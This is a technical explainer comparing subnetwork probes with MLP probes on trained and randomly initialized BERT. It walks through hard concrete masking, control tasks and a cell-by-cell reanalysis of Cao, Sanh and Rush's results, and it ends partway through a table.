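# Subnetwork probing compared with MLP probes on trained and randomly initialized models

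## What is a probe, and why test it on a model with random weights?

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal representations. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained language model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text, such as which words are nouns, from the numbers the model computes. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on simple word vectors, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places its most productive years between 2016 and 2019.

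### The model and the classifier on top

Much of this work uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a sentence into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and assigns each piece an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the standard version. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence. BERT adds a vector for the piece's position, then passes the results through twelve transformer layers, together called the encoder. Each layer updates every vector with information from the other words. After the last layer, "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

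Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a text and having it predict them from the rest. This training used no grammatical labels, which is why it is interesting to find grammar in the model. Freezing the model keeps its 110 million parameters at the values they had after this training, so only the probe's own weights change.

A linear probe takes the vector h of one word and computes softmax(Ah + b). With BERT's vectors, the matrix A turns 768 numbers into one score per possible label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is only a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative values to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no weighted sum picks out, but it also makes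 the probe bigger. With 45 labels, a linear probe on BERT's vectors has about 35,000 parameters, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 814,000. Both are parametric probes because they add new trained weights on top of the model's representations.

### Three tasks

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) proposes a probe that switches off parts of BERT instead of adding a hidden layer as an MLP probe would. The paper tests this probe on three standard tasks.

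Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word its grammatical category. In "Soon she was running the office", "soon" is an adverb, "she" a pronoun and "office" a noun. The metric is accuracy, the share of words tagged correctly.

Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In the same sentence, "she" attaches to "running" as its subject, and "office" attaches to "running" as its object. The metric is the labeled attachment score, the share of words for which the probe gets both the link and the relation right. A probe that attaches "office" to "running" but labels it the subject gets no credit for that word.

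Named entity recognition finds names and sorts them by type. In "Merkel visited Siemens in Munich", Merkel is a person, Siemens an organization and Munich a location. Most words in a text are not part of a name, so a probe that never marked anything would have high accuracy. The metric is therefore F1, which would be zero for such a probe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of marked names that are correct) and recall (the fraction of real names that the probe marked).

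### Whose accuracy is it?

Suppose a probe tags 97% of words correctly. Some of that success comes from the model and some from the probe, which was trained on thousands of labeled sentences.

An experiment by Devlin and colleagues shows how much of a score can come from the classifier. They trained a sizable classifier, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word) running in both directions, to recognize named entities from frozen BERT vectors. It reached an F1 of 96.1, close to the 96.4 they got by retraining all of BERT. The same LSTM reached 91.0 using only the embeddings, without any of BERT's twelve layers. This did not matter for building a good entity recognizer, which was their goal, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the score to learn what the twelve layers encode.

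A weaker classifier is an obvious remedy, but it can miss information that the model stores in a form no weighted sum recovers. Cao and colleagues write that a linear probe is insufficient for the non-linear patterns in neural models, while a deeper MLP is complex enough to learn the task by itself. As long as the vectors still determine which words were in the sentence, a large enough probe with enough labeled data can learn any task from them, including tasks unrelated to the model. Belinkov describes one camp that recommends linear probes and another that recommends the most complex probe available, arguing that it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains.

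Either way, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers have settled on two comparisons.

### Randomizing the model

One comparison runs the same probe on an untrained model. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on several objectives, including language modeling and translation, using up to 63 million sentences. They also kept untrained LSTMs with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. On top of each frozen network, they trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict part-of-speech tags, using a corpus of about 50,000 sentences and 45 distinct tags. Their baseline used no network and gave each word its most frequent tag in the tagged training data.

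| Share of the probe's training data | Best trained LSTM | Untrained LSTM | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one and scored higher than the networks trained to reproduce their own input. The pattern was similar on supertagging, a harder task with 1,327 possible labels describing how each word combines with its neighbors. The untrained network scored 85.4, compared with 93.1 for the best trained one.

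A probe can score 93.8 on a network with random weights because those weights scramble the input without erasing it. Each word always gets the same arbitrary vector, and the random recurrent layer mixes in traces of the nearby words. Zhang and Bowman guessed that the probe was learning to recognize particular configurations of words and memorizing their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighboring word from a single hidden vector, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The data in the table also fit their guess. Memorizing takes many examples, and when the probe had only 1% of the training data, the untrained network fell below the most-frequent-tag rule while the best trained one lost about two points.

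The key measure is the trained-minus-random gap, which is a probe's score on the trained model minus its score on a randomized model. In this experiment, the gap is 3.2 points when the probe is trained on all the data, 5.5 with a tenth of it and 20.3 with a hundredth, even though the kind of network and the probe's architecture stay the same. The gap therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the size of the probe's training set, so a wide gap alone doesn't show that the probe is small.

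The comparison also depends on how much of the model one randomizes. Cao and colleagues randomize BERT in two ways. Their reset encoder has twelve random layers but keeps the trained word embeddings, while reset all randomizes the embeddings too. A probe on the reset encoder still has access to everything that training put into the embeddings, which is a lot for tagging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared linear tagging probes on BERT with the same probes on 100 random reinitializations, and only BERT's middle layers did statistically significantly better. The paper's explanation is that much of the part-of-speech information is already available in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. On this account, BERT's other layers contain the information but don't add much to it.

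Tests on random weights have since raised doubts about other tools. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, and found similar automated interpretability scores for trained and randomized models.

### Randomizing the labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, left the model unchanged and replaced the labels. Their control task for tagging randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence, so "office" might always be labeled an adverb. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can score well only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's control-task selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the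 control task, using the same model for both.

They used ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and consists of LSTM layers on top of character-based embeddings. On its first layer, an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3% of words correctly. It scored 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5, which means the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. A linear probe tagged 97.2% correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP was therefore 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% and its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing probes at the time, did not improve selectivity.

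Linear probes are not always better, though. For dependencies, Hewitt and Liang asked only which word each word attaches to. In their control task, each word type always attached to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last. The MLP scored 92.3 on the real links and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a better selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0 on the real links. Part of that shortfall is probably syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract, a drawback of weak probes that people had worried about.

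Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorize word types, which limits where they apply. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. They also serve no purpose when no test word appears in the training data, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues about its own character-counting probes. They are still regularly used for word-level properties. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, for example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity to measure what linear probes can decode from two language models during training.

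### What the two checks measure

The random-weight baseline changes the model and keeps the labels, while the control task does the opposite. Hewitt and Liang ran both on the same tagging data, so the two can be compared. Their randomized model was an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained embeddings, which is similar to the reset encoder.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
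|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The MLP probe on ELMo's second layer has a trained-minus-random gap of −0.1, which suggests that the layer learned nothing about parts of speech from training. But its selectivity is more than five times its value on the untrained network, which suggests the opposite. Hewitt and Liang favor the selectivity result. They argue that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that still tags well there must be using something else. That seems right to me, because too cautious a reading of the gap would miss a real difference between the two networks.

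The same table shows why neither number measures the probe alone. The MLP had the same design, with 1,000 hidden units, in all three rows, but subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 95.5, 92.8 and 88.2. The scores differ because the probe could identify the word from its input more easily in some rows than in others.

A probe's capacity is meant to describe how many different labelings it can fit, regardless of what the underlying model has learned. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more capacity than a linear probe. In the table, the linear probe is more selective on every row, and on ELMo's first layer it also has the wider trained-minus-random gap (0.9 points against 0.2). But low capacity doesn't guarantee high selectivity. A probe that labels every word "noun" can fit only one labeling, and its trained-minus-random gap is zero.

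Cao and colleagues claim that their subnetwork probe has both lower capacity and greater selectivity than an MLP probe, describing it as better at finding properties and less able to learn the tasks on its own. Lower capacity would mean that it can fit fewer labelings, and greater selectivity that its score depends more on what the model learned in training. These claims are separate, so evidence for one supports the other only if an argument connects them.

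## How does each probe work, step by step?

Both probes start with the same frozen BERT and end with a classification head, the trained output layer that turns BERT's final vectors into labels. The MLP probe adds a hidden layer between BERT and this head. The subnetwork probe instead sets some of BERT's weights to zero, and choosing which ones is the hard part.

### A gate for every weight

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a weight and 0 removes it. A mask with d entries has 2^d possible settings, far too many to try one by one. Gradient descent can't search them directly either, because it trains a network through many small changes and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1.

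In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) got around this with a random gate that can also take values between 0 and 1. They wanted to make networks smaller, so they trained the weights and gates together. Cao and colleagues use the same gate but keep BERT's weights fixed.

Each weight φᵢ gets a score θᵢ, a real number that training can raise or lower. At every training step, the program draws a random number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the gate Zᵢ in two stages:

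Sᵢ = σ((log(uᵢ / (1 − uᵢ)) + θᵢ) / β)

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2Sᵢ − 0.1))

The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Lower values of the temperature β make S cluster more strongly near 0 and 1. The second line stretches S from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clamps it, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. BERT then runs with Zᵢφᵢ in place of φᵢ. Louizos and colleagues named the distribution of Z the hard concrete distribution.

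Cao and colleagues don't state their temperature, but Louizos and colleagues used 2/3. At that temperature, a gate with a score of 1 gives these values for three different draws:

| Random draw u | S | After stretching | Gate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| 0.70 | 0.941 | 1.029 | 1 |

In the middle row, log(0.3/0.7) is −0.847. Adding the score gives 0.153, dividing by 2/3 gives 0.229, and the sigmoid of 0.229 is 0.557. Stretching turns this into 0.568. If the weight behind the gate were 0.5, BERT would use 0.284 for that step. Over many draws, this gate would be exactly 0 about 7% of the time, exactly 1 about 35% of the time, and in between otherwise.

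Stretching S allows a gate to be exactly 0. A sigmoid can approach 0 but never reach it, so clamping S directly would change nothing, and every weight would stay in the network at some strength. After stretching, clamping gives a gate of exactly 0 for any S below 1/12 and exactly 1 for any S above 11/12.

### The training objective

Let f be BERT with its classification head, and L the loss for a sentence x with correct labels y. Cao and colleagues minimize the average over the training data of

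E[L(f(x; φ∗Z), y)] + λR(θ)

where φ∗Z means that each weight is multiplied by its gate, and E is the average over the random draws. Computing that average exactly would mean running BERT for every possible set of draws, so they estimate it from a single one.

The term R(θ) is a penalty on keeping weights. It equals the average probability that a gate is not zero:

R(θ) = (1/d) Σ σ(θᵢ − β log(0.1/1.1))

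For the gate above, with its score of 1, the probability of being non-zero is σ(1 + 1.599) = 0.931, which matches the 7% chance of an exact zero. Lowering the score to −4 would reduce this probability to 0.083. Without the stretch, the penalty would be useless because every gate would be non-zero with probability 1, whatever its score. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of a weight, so merely shrinking a weight doesn't reduce it.

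λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cao and colleagues raise it to 1 in their main experiments. This is fairly mild because R is an average and can't exceed 1. Closing another tenth of the gates lowers the penalty by about 0.1. If closing them raises the average task loss by more than that, the objective is lower with them open.

One training step then goes like this:

1. Draw a random number for each gate and compute all the gates.
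2. Multiply BERT's weights by their gates and run the resulting network on some training sentences.
3. Pass the final vectors through the head and compare its predictions with the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective, and use it to update the scores and the head. BERT's weights stay as they were.

The random draws help with the last step. In the middle row of the table, a small increase in the score would raise the gate by about 0.44 times as much, so gradient descent can use the task loss to determine which way to move the score. In the other two rows, the clamp holds the gate at 0 or 1, so a small change in the score has no effect on the task loss. But the gate gets a new draw at the next training step. Even at a score of −4, the gate lands between 0 and 1 on about 8% of draws, so a weight that the probe has almost removed can still come back.

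Cao and colleagues train for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on every task. They use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.2 for the scores and 0.00005 for the head. A score has to move several units to turn a mostly open gate into a mostly closed one, so a learning rate suited to the head would barely change the mask.

They also departed from earlier work by phasing in the penalty. λ is zero for the first quarter of training, rises linearly over the next half, and stays at its maximum for the final quarter. For the first seven and a half of the 30 epochs, training adjusts the scores only for the task, so the gates and the head have some time to adapt to each other before the penalty begins to encourage removing weights.

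### From whole matrices to single weights

A gate can control one weight or a block of weights. The weights in a block share one score and one random draw, so the probe keeps or removes them together.

Cao and colleagues applied masks to 72 matrices, six in each of BERT's twelve layers, and gave the size of each as 768 by 768. (In the standard BERT, two of the six are four times that size.) They tried nine sizes for the block of weights that each gate covers: an entire matrix; 192, 24, 6 or 1 columns; and 192, 24, 6 or 1 weights within a column.

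The main experiments use neuron-level masks, which have one gate per column of a weight matrix. In the product Wx, each column of W contains all the weights that multiply one entry of x, so closing a column's gate removes that entry from the calculation. A weight-level mask could remove the entry's influence on some outputs and keep it on others, which allows many more subnetworks but requires many more gates.

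### From random gates to a fixed mask

After training, a gate's value still depends on a random draw, but testing the probe requires one fixed network. Louizos and colleagues leave out the draw and set the gate to min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(θ) − 0.1)), where θ is the gate's score. A score of 1 gives 0.777. Scores below about −2.4 give exactly 0, scores above about 2.4 give exactly 1, and scores in between give fractions, so the final mask isn't always binary.

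Cao and colleagues don't state how they set the gates for testing, but their reported scores probably come from binary masks. They define a subnetwork as the model with some weights set to zero, and they count one bit per gate, which only makes sense if each gate ends up fully open or fully closed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the original method as fixing the mask to binary values at the end of training. In their own adaptation, they round each entry to 0 or 1, so 0.777 would become 1. If the gates kept fractional values, the probe would adjust the strength of BERT's weights as well as select among them.

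### The MLP probe

The baseline, MLP-1, is much simpler:

MLP-1(x) = ReLU(LayerNorm(UVᵀx))

Here x is the vector for one word after BERT's last layer, and U and V are trained matrices with 768 rows and r columns. Multiplying x by Vᵀ reduces it to r numbers, and multiplying the result by U expands it back to 768. LayerNorm then shifts and rescales these numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ReLU replaces the negative ones with 0, and the resulting vector goes to the head.

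V and U have no non-linear step between them, so together they act as one 768-by-768 matrix. The number r limits the rank of that matrix, which is the number of independent features of x that can pass through it. Cao and colleagues use r = 768 by default, which imposes no limit, and try eight smaller values down to 1 to make the probe simpler.

When r = 1, Vᵀx is a single number that scales a fixed vector, U. LayerNorm removes the number's size and keeps only its sign, so in practice the head receives one of just two vectors. The probe can therefore predict at most two tags, however much BERT encodes about parts of speech. A low score for the smallest MLP-1 is partly due to LayerNorm's position in the formula.

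### The two pipelines side by side

Writing g for BERT's encoder and cls for the classification head, the full probes are:

Subnetwork probe: cls(g(x; φ∗Z))

MLP probe: cls(MLP-1(g(x; φ)))

In this notation, x is the input sentence, and MLP-1 acts separately on each vector that the encoder produces.

Both probes use the same head designs. For part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, the head is a linear layer followed by softmax, with dropout that zeroes a random tenth of its inputs during training. Parsing needs a score for every pair of words, because a word such as "she" could attach to any other word in the sentence. For this, Cao and colleagues use a biaffine head, a design from a 2016 parser by Dozat and Manning. For two words with vectors h and k, it computes hᵀWk, then adds a weighted sum of each vector's entries and a constant. This is the bilinear probe that Hewitt and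 Liang used for dependencies, with extra linear terms. The head uses further scores of the same form to choose the name of the relation.

The subnetwork probe trains some new real-valued weights in addition to its mask. With every gate open, the tagging version would be an ordinary linear probe on BERT's last layer. Linear probes can memorize a fair amount by themselves, as Hewitt and Liang's did on the control task, and anything the mask can learn adds to that.

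The order of training also matters, and accounts of it differ. Conmy and colleagues write that Cao and colleagues train the linear head after learning the mask. Cao and colleagues describe gradient descent on the head and the mask, and NeuroSurgeon, a software library that reimplements their probe, trains both at the same time. Joint training lets the mask adapt BERT's output to the head while the head adapts to the mask. A head trained afterward would have to work with whatever vectors the finished mask produced.

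The probes differ mainly in where they intervene. MLP-1 leaves BERT's calculations alone and changes one word's final vector at a time, so it can't use information from a neighboring word or an earlier layer unless that information is still present in the final vector. The mask acts inside every layer, including on the attention matrices, which control how much each word's vector takes from the others. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the mask can also bypass much of a layer by removing most of its weights. Doing this in the late layers lets the results of the earlier ones reach the head with less interference.

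Cao and colleagues count this access to the entire model as one of their probe's strengths. It helps the probe find a property that BERT computes in the middle layers and then partly overwrites. But it also complicates the comparison with MLP-1. If the subnetwork probe scores higher on trained BERT, the difference could come from information that MLP-1 never receives, so it might tell us little about which probe can fit more labelings.

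### A gate without randomness

Many later studies train masks by a different method called continuous sparsification, which comes from Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. Each weight again has a score θ, but the gate is simply σ(kθ), with no random draw. The multiplier k starts at 1 and grows exponentially during training. Savarese and colleagues found a final value of 500 sufficient. Two scores close to zero show the effect:

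| Point in training | k | Gate for θ = 0.05 | Gate for θ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| Halfway | 22.4 | 0.754 | 0.246 |
| End | 500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At first, both gates are about half open, and small changes in the scores change the loss smoothly. By the end, each gate's value depends almost entirely on the sign of its score. The final mask assigns 1 to every positive score and 0 to every negative one. Savarese and colleagues require a binary mask because otherwise the method would also learn the magnitudes of the weights. The penalty is λ times the sum of the gates, so unlike the hard concrete penalty, it falls when a gate partly closes.

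They criticized random gates for two reasons. The same input can give quite different outputs from one run to the next, which makes training noisy, and the fixed mask used at test time may not be one the network trained with. They also cite Gale and colleagues, who could not use the method of Louizos and colleagues to make a residual network sparse without its accuracy falling to chance. These problems arose in pruning, where the weights were changing along with the gates, and may be less serious in a probe, whose weights are frozen.

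In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) used continuous sparsification to search frozen GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for subnetworks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one alone. Their loss compares the masked model's predictions with two-token (bigram) statistics and adds a penalty on the average gate. They needed no new classification head because a language model's output layer already predicts tokens. They left that layer and the embeddings unmasked. In the largest Pythia model, they found a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside those layers whose surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each token is, correlated at 0.959 with that of the bigram statistics. A subnetwork probe as originally defined would also have trained a head, which could have accounted for part of such a result.

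### The original method in a 2025 study

Researchers also still use random gates. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) applies the hard concrete version to a question about grammar.

One study tested whether a transformer can handle a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar position. A small model with three encoder and three decoder layers was trained on 80,000 artificial sentences in which a prepositional phrase could modify only a direct object, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". It was then tested on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). One version of the model translated English into Japanese, and another turned sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing.

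For each new position, they trained a weight-level mask on some of the new sentences and tested it on the rest, using a threshold to set each gate to 0 or 1. The table gives the percentage of sentences with entirely correct output, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Position of the phrase | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
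| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The subnetworks also kept at least 94% accuracy on the familiar kind of sentence. The masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers, so the subnetworks were not especially sparse.

Kumon and Yanaka took the improvement as evidence that part of the trained model already implements some algorithm for the new sentences. They then removed grammatical information from the model's internal vectors to see what the algorithm relied on. For phrases that modify indirect objects, removing all information about how words group into phrases brought the subnetwork's accuracy close to zero. But removing only the information about those phrases lowered accuracy by less than they would expect from a model that applied the grammatical rule, so they concluded that the subnetwork partly uses some other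 solution.

This conclusion depends on the solution coming from the model. Kumon and Yanaka justify that assumption by citing Cao and colleagues' claim that a mask doesn't learn much of the task. Yet they trained their masks on exactly the kind of sentence the model had never encountered, and in translation one mask raised accuracy from 0% to 57%, although results varied widely between runs.

The results at different points in the model's training offer some support for the assumption. In translation, with phrases on indirect objects, the subnetwork's accuracy kept improving through all 500 epochs, while the whole model's accuracy rose only slightly. The masks were therefore using something the weights had gained from training, though the masks could still have supplied part of the solution themselves.

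## What did the two probes score on trained and randomized BERT?

Cao and colleagues tested both probes on the uncased version of BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case. For tagging and parsing, they used an English treebank from the Universal Dependencies project, training on 12,541 sentences and scoring on the 2,002 in its development set. For named entities, they used news text from the CoNLL 2003 competition, with 13,862 training examples and 3,235 test examples.

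The subnetwork probe used neuron-level masks with a maximum penalty of 1, and MLP-1 had its full rank of 768. For reference, the experiment also included fine-tuning each model, which trains all of BERT's weights along with the head. Fine-tuning can overwrite whatever the model encodes, so it isn't a probe, but it gives a rough idea of how well the same network can do with the same sentences.

| Task | Version of BERT | Subnetwork probe | MLP-1 | Fine-tuning |
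|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (accuracy) | Trained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Reset encoder | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Reset all | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Parsing (labeled attachment) | Trained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Reset encoder | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Reset all | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entities (F1) | Trained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Reset encoder | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
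| | Reset all | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

For Cao and colleagues, an ideal probe scores high on trained BERT and low on both randomized versions. The "reset encoder" version keeps the trained word embeddings, while "reset all" randomizes them too.

### Checking the claim cell by cell

In their abstract, Cao and colleagues write that the subnetwork probe is more accurate than an MLP on pretrained models and less accurate on random ones. Subtracting MLP-1's score from the subnetwork probe's tests both halves of that sentence:

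| Task | Trained BERT | Reset encoder | Reset all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | +3.14 | +1.00 | +2.37 |
| Parsing | +10.21 | +0.22 | −2.97 |
| Named entities | +3.14 | −1.26 | −22.42 |

The claim about trained models holds on all three tasks, but the claim about random models holds in only three of six comparisons. It fails in both tagging comparisons, so by the paper's own test, the subnetwork probe learned more of that task by itself than MLP-1 did.

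The claim in the paper's results section is narrower than the one in the abstract. It omits tagging and describes the subnetwork probe's scores on random models as much lower than the MLP probe's for parsing and named entities. This still overstates the difference for parsing, where the subnetwork probe scored three points lower with everything reset and slightly higher with only the encoder reset.

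The 0.22-point difference on parsing is too small to show that either probe did better. The development set has about 25,000 words, according to *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023), which probed BERT on the same treebank, so a score near 54% has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The only large difference in the claimed direction on a random model is the 22.42 points for named entities with everything reset.

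### Where the wider gap comes from

The trained-minus-random gap combines the two halves of the claim, so a probe can have a wider gap because it scores higher on the trained model, lower on the random one, or both. Write T for a score on trained BERT and R for a score on a randomized version, with s for the subnetwork probe and m for MLP-1. The difference between their gaps then splits into two parts:

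(Tₛ − Rₛ) − (Tₘ − Rₘ) = (Tₛ − Tₘ) + (Rₘ − Rₛ)

The last two columns of this table give the two parts. A negative number in the final column means the subnetwork probe scored higher on the random model, which narrows its gap.

| Comparison | Subnetwork gap | MLP-1 gap | Difference | From higher trained score | From lower random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, reset encoder | 5.86 | 3.72 | 2.14 | 3.14 | −1.00 |
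| Tagging, reset all | 21.86 | 21.09 | 0.77 | 3.14 | −2.37 |
| Parsing, reset encoder | 32.55 | 22.56 | 9.99 | 10.21 | −0.22 |
| Parsing, reset all | 47.02 | 33.84 | 13.18 | 10.21 | 2.97 |
| Named entities, reset encoder | 19.85 | 15.45 | 4.40 | 3.14 | 1.26 |
| Named entities, reset all | 57.11 | 31.55 | 25.56 | 3.14 | 22.42 |

The subnetwork probe has a wider gap between trained and randomized BERT than the MLP probe in all six rows, though it doesn't score lower on randomized BERT in all of them. In the first five rows, its gaps are wider by a total of 30.48 points, of which 29.84 come from higher scores on trained BERT and 0.64 from lower scores on randomized BERT.

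Most of the subnetwork probe's advantage therefore comes from its higher scores on trained BERT. This is some evidence that it finds more in the trained model, but poor evidence that it learns less by itself. A probe with more capacity than MLP-1 could also widen the gap between trained and random scores in this way, if the extra capacity helped more on trained BERT than on a random network.

Fine-tuning has far more capacity than either probe, yet it has the widest gap between trained BERT and the reset encoder on tagging. Its score falls by 9.22 points, compared with 5.86 for the subnetwork probe and 3.72 for MLP-1.

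### Raising the penalty

The main table uses the weakest of four penalties that Cao and colleagues tried. In an appendix, they report the same experiment with penalties of 5, 25 and 125, which push the probe to remove more of BERT. Each entry below gives the scores on trained BERT, the reset encoder and reset all, in that order. The last column counts how many comparisons with MLP-1 the subnetwork probe wins, where a win is a higher score on trained BERT or a lower score on a random version.

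| Penalty | Tagging | Parsing | Named entities | Wins out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.39 / 87.53 / 71.53 | 86.86 / 54.31 / 39.84 | 87.94 / 68.09 / 30.83 | 6 |
| 5 | 92.41 / 87.20 / 70.45 | 85.99 / 54.93 / 43.36 | 84.48 / 65.18 / 22.92 | 4 |
| 25 | 90.66 / 86.23 / 68.65 | 83.12 / 54.41 / 41.43 | 72.26 / 57.82 / 3.41 | 7 |
| 125 | 84.86 / 86.10 / 66.39 | 74.49 / 53.70 / 43.07 | 50.67 / 57.56 / 2.04 | 5 |
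| MLP-1 | 90.25 / 86.53 / 69.16 | 76.65 / 54.09 / 42.81 | 84.80 / 69.35 / 53.25 | |

No single penalty lets the subnetwork probe beat MLP-1 in all nine comparisons. With a penalty of 25, it wins all three on tagging, by half a point or less, but loses by 12.5 points on named entities in trained BERT. With a penalty of 1, it wins all three on named entities but loses two of three on tagging. On parsing, no penalty wins all three. Choosing a different penalty for each task would give the subnetwork probe eight wins out of nine, but anyone doing this would need to choose the penalties on separate data and tune MLP-1 for each task in the same way.

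Cao and colleagues say their method is consistently more selective than MLP-1 except at the highest penalty. If "more selective" means having a larger gap between scores on the trained and randomized models, their results support this in 17 of 18 comparisons at the three lower penalties. The exception is named entities at a penalty of 25, where the gap between the trained model and the reset encoder is 14.44 points for their method and 15.45 for MLP-1.

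At 125, the probe scores lower on trained BERT than on the reset encoder in two tasks. It tags 84.86% of words correctly on trained BERT and 86.10% on the reset encoder, and its named-entity score is about seven points lower on trained BERT. BERT certainly encodes more about names than its embeddings do, so a strong enough penalty can make a subnetwork probe miss a property that the model encodes.

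### Named entities with everything reset

Nearly all the evidence that the subnetwork probe learns less by itself comes from the cell with the 22-point difference. The penalty has an unusually large effect in that cell. Raising it from 1 to 25 lowers the score from 30.83 to 3.41, while the tagging score on the same random model drops by less than three points.

The metric is one likely reason. A probe with little useful information can keep its average loss fairly low by labeling almost every word "not a name", which brings its F1 close to zero. The subnetwork probe's penalty on the weights it keeps encourages this outcome, since keeping the weights that would help with a few names may increase the penalty by more than it reduces the average loss. MLP-1 has no such penalty, so ignoring those names would not lower its training loss.

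Random models look much better on the same task when scored by accuracy instead of F1. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on CoNLL with a BERT whose weights were all random. Their published figures imply that a linear probe labeled about 83% of words correctly and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units about 85%, compared with about 97% for both on trained BERT. So two probes can have similar accuracy on a random model even if their F1 scores are far apart.

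Cao and colleagues didn't report a run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the probe scored 30.83 because masks over random weights cannot pick out names or because the penalty kept it from finding masks that can. Their scores on random models also come only from neuron-level masks, so we don't know how weight-level masks, which have far more settings, would score.

### Was MLP-1 a fair opponent?

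The main table contains no plain linear probe. Comparing one with the subnetwork probe would have isolated what the mask contributes. Other groups have published linear probe scores for the same treebank.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on each layer of cased BERT-base. Their last-layer probe, which had no hidden layer or mask, tagged 93.86% of words correctly, 3.6 points more than MLP-1 and half a point more than the subnetwork probe.

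Ray Choudhury and Kalra also probed the last layer of cased BERT, with a linear probe and an MLP. To measure how much probes rely on memorizing words, they compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy after removing the words that a probe could have memorized. They published the filtered accuracy and the percentage drop, which for the MLP are 79.93% and 15.76%. Its accuracy on the full test set was therefore 79.93 / (1 − 0.1576), or about 94.9%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the lower half of this table.

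| Tagging probe | Trained BERT | All weights random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probe (Cao and colleagues) | 93.4 | 71.5 | 21.9 |
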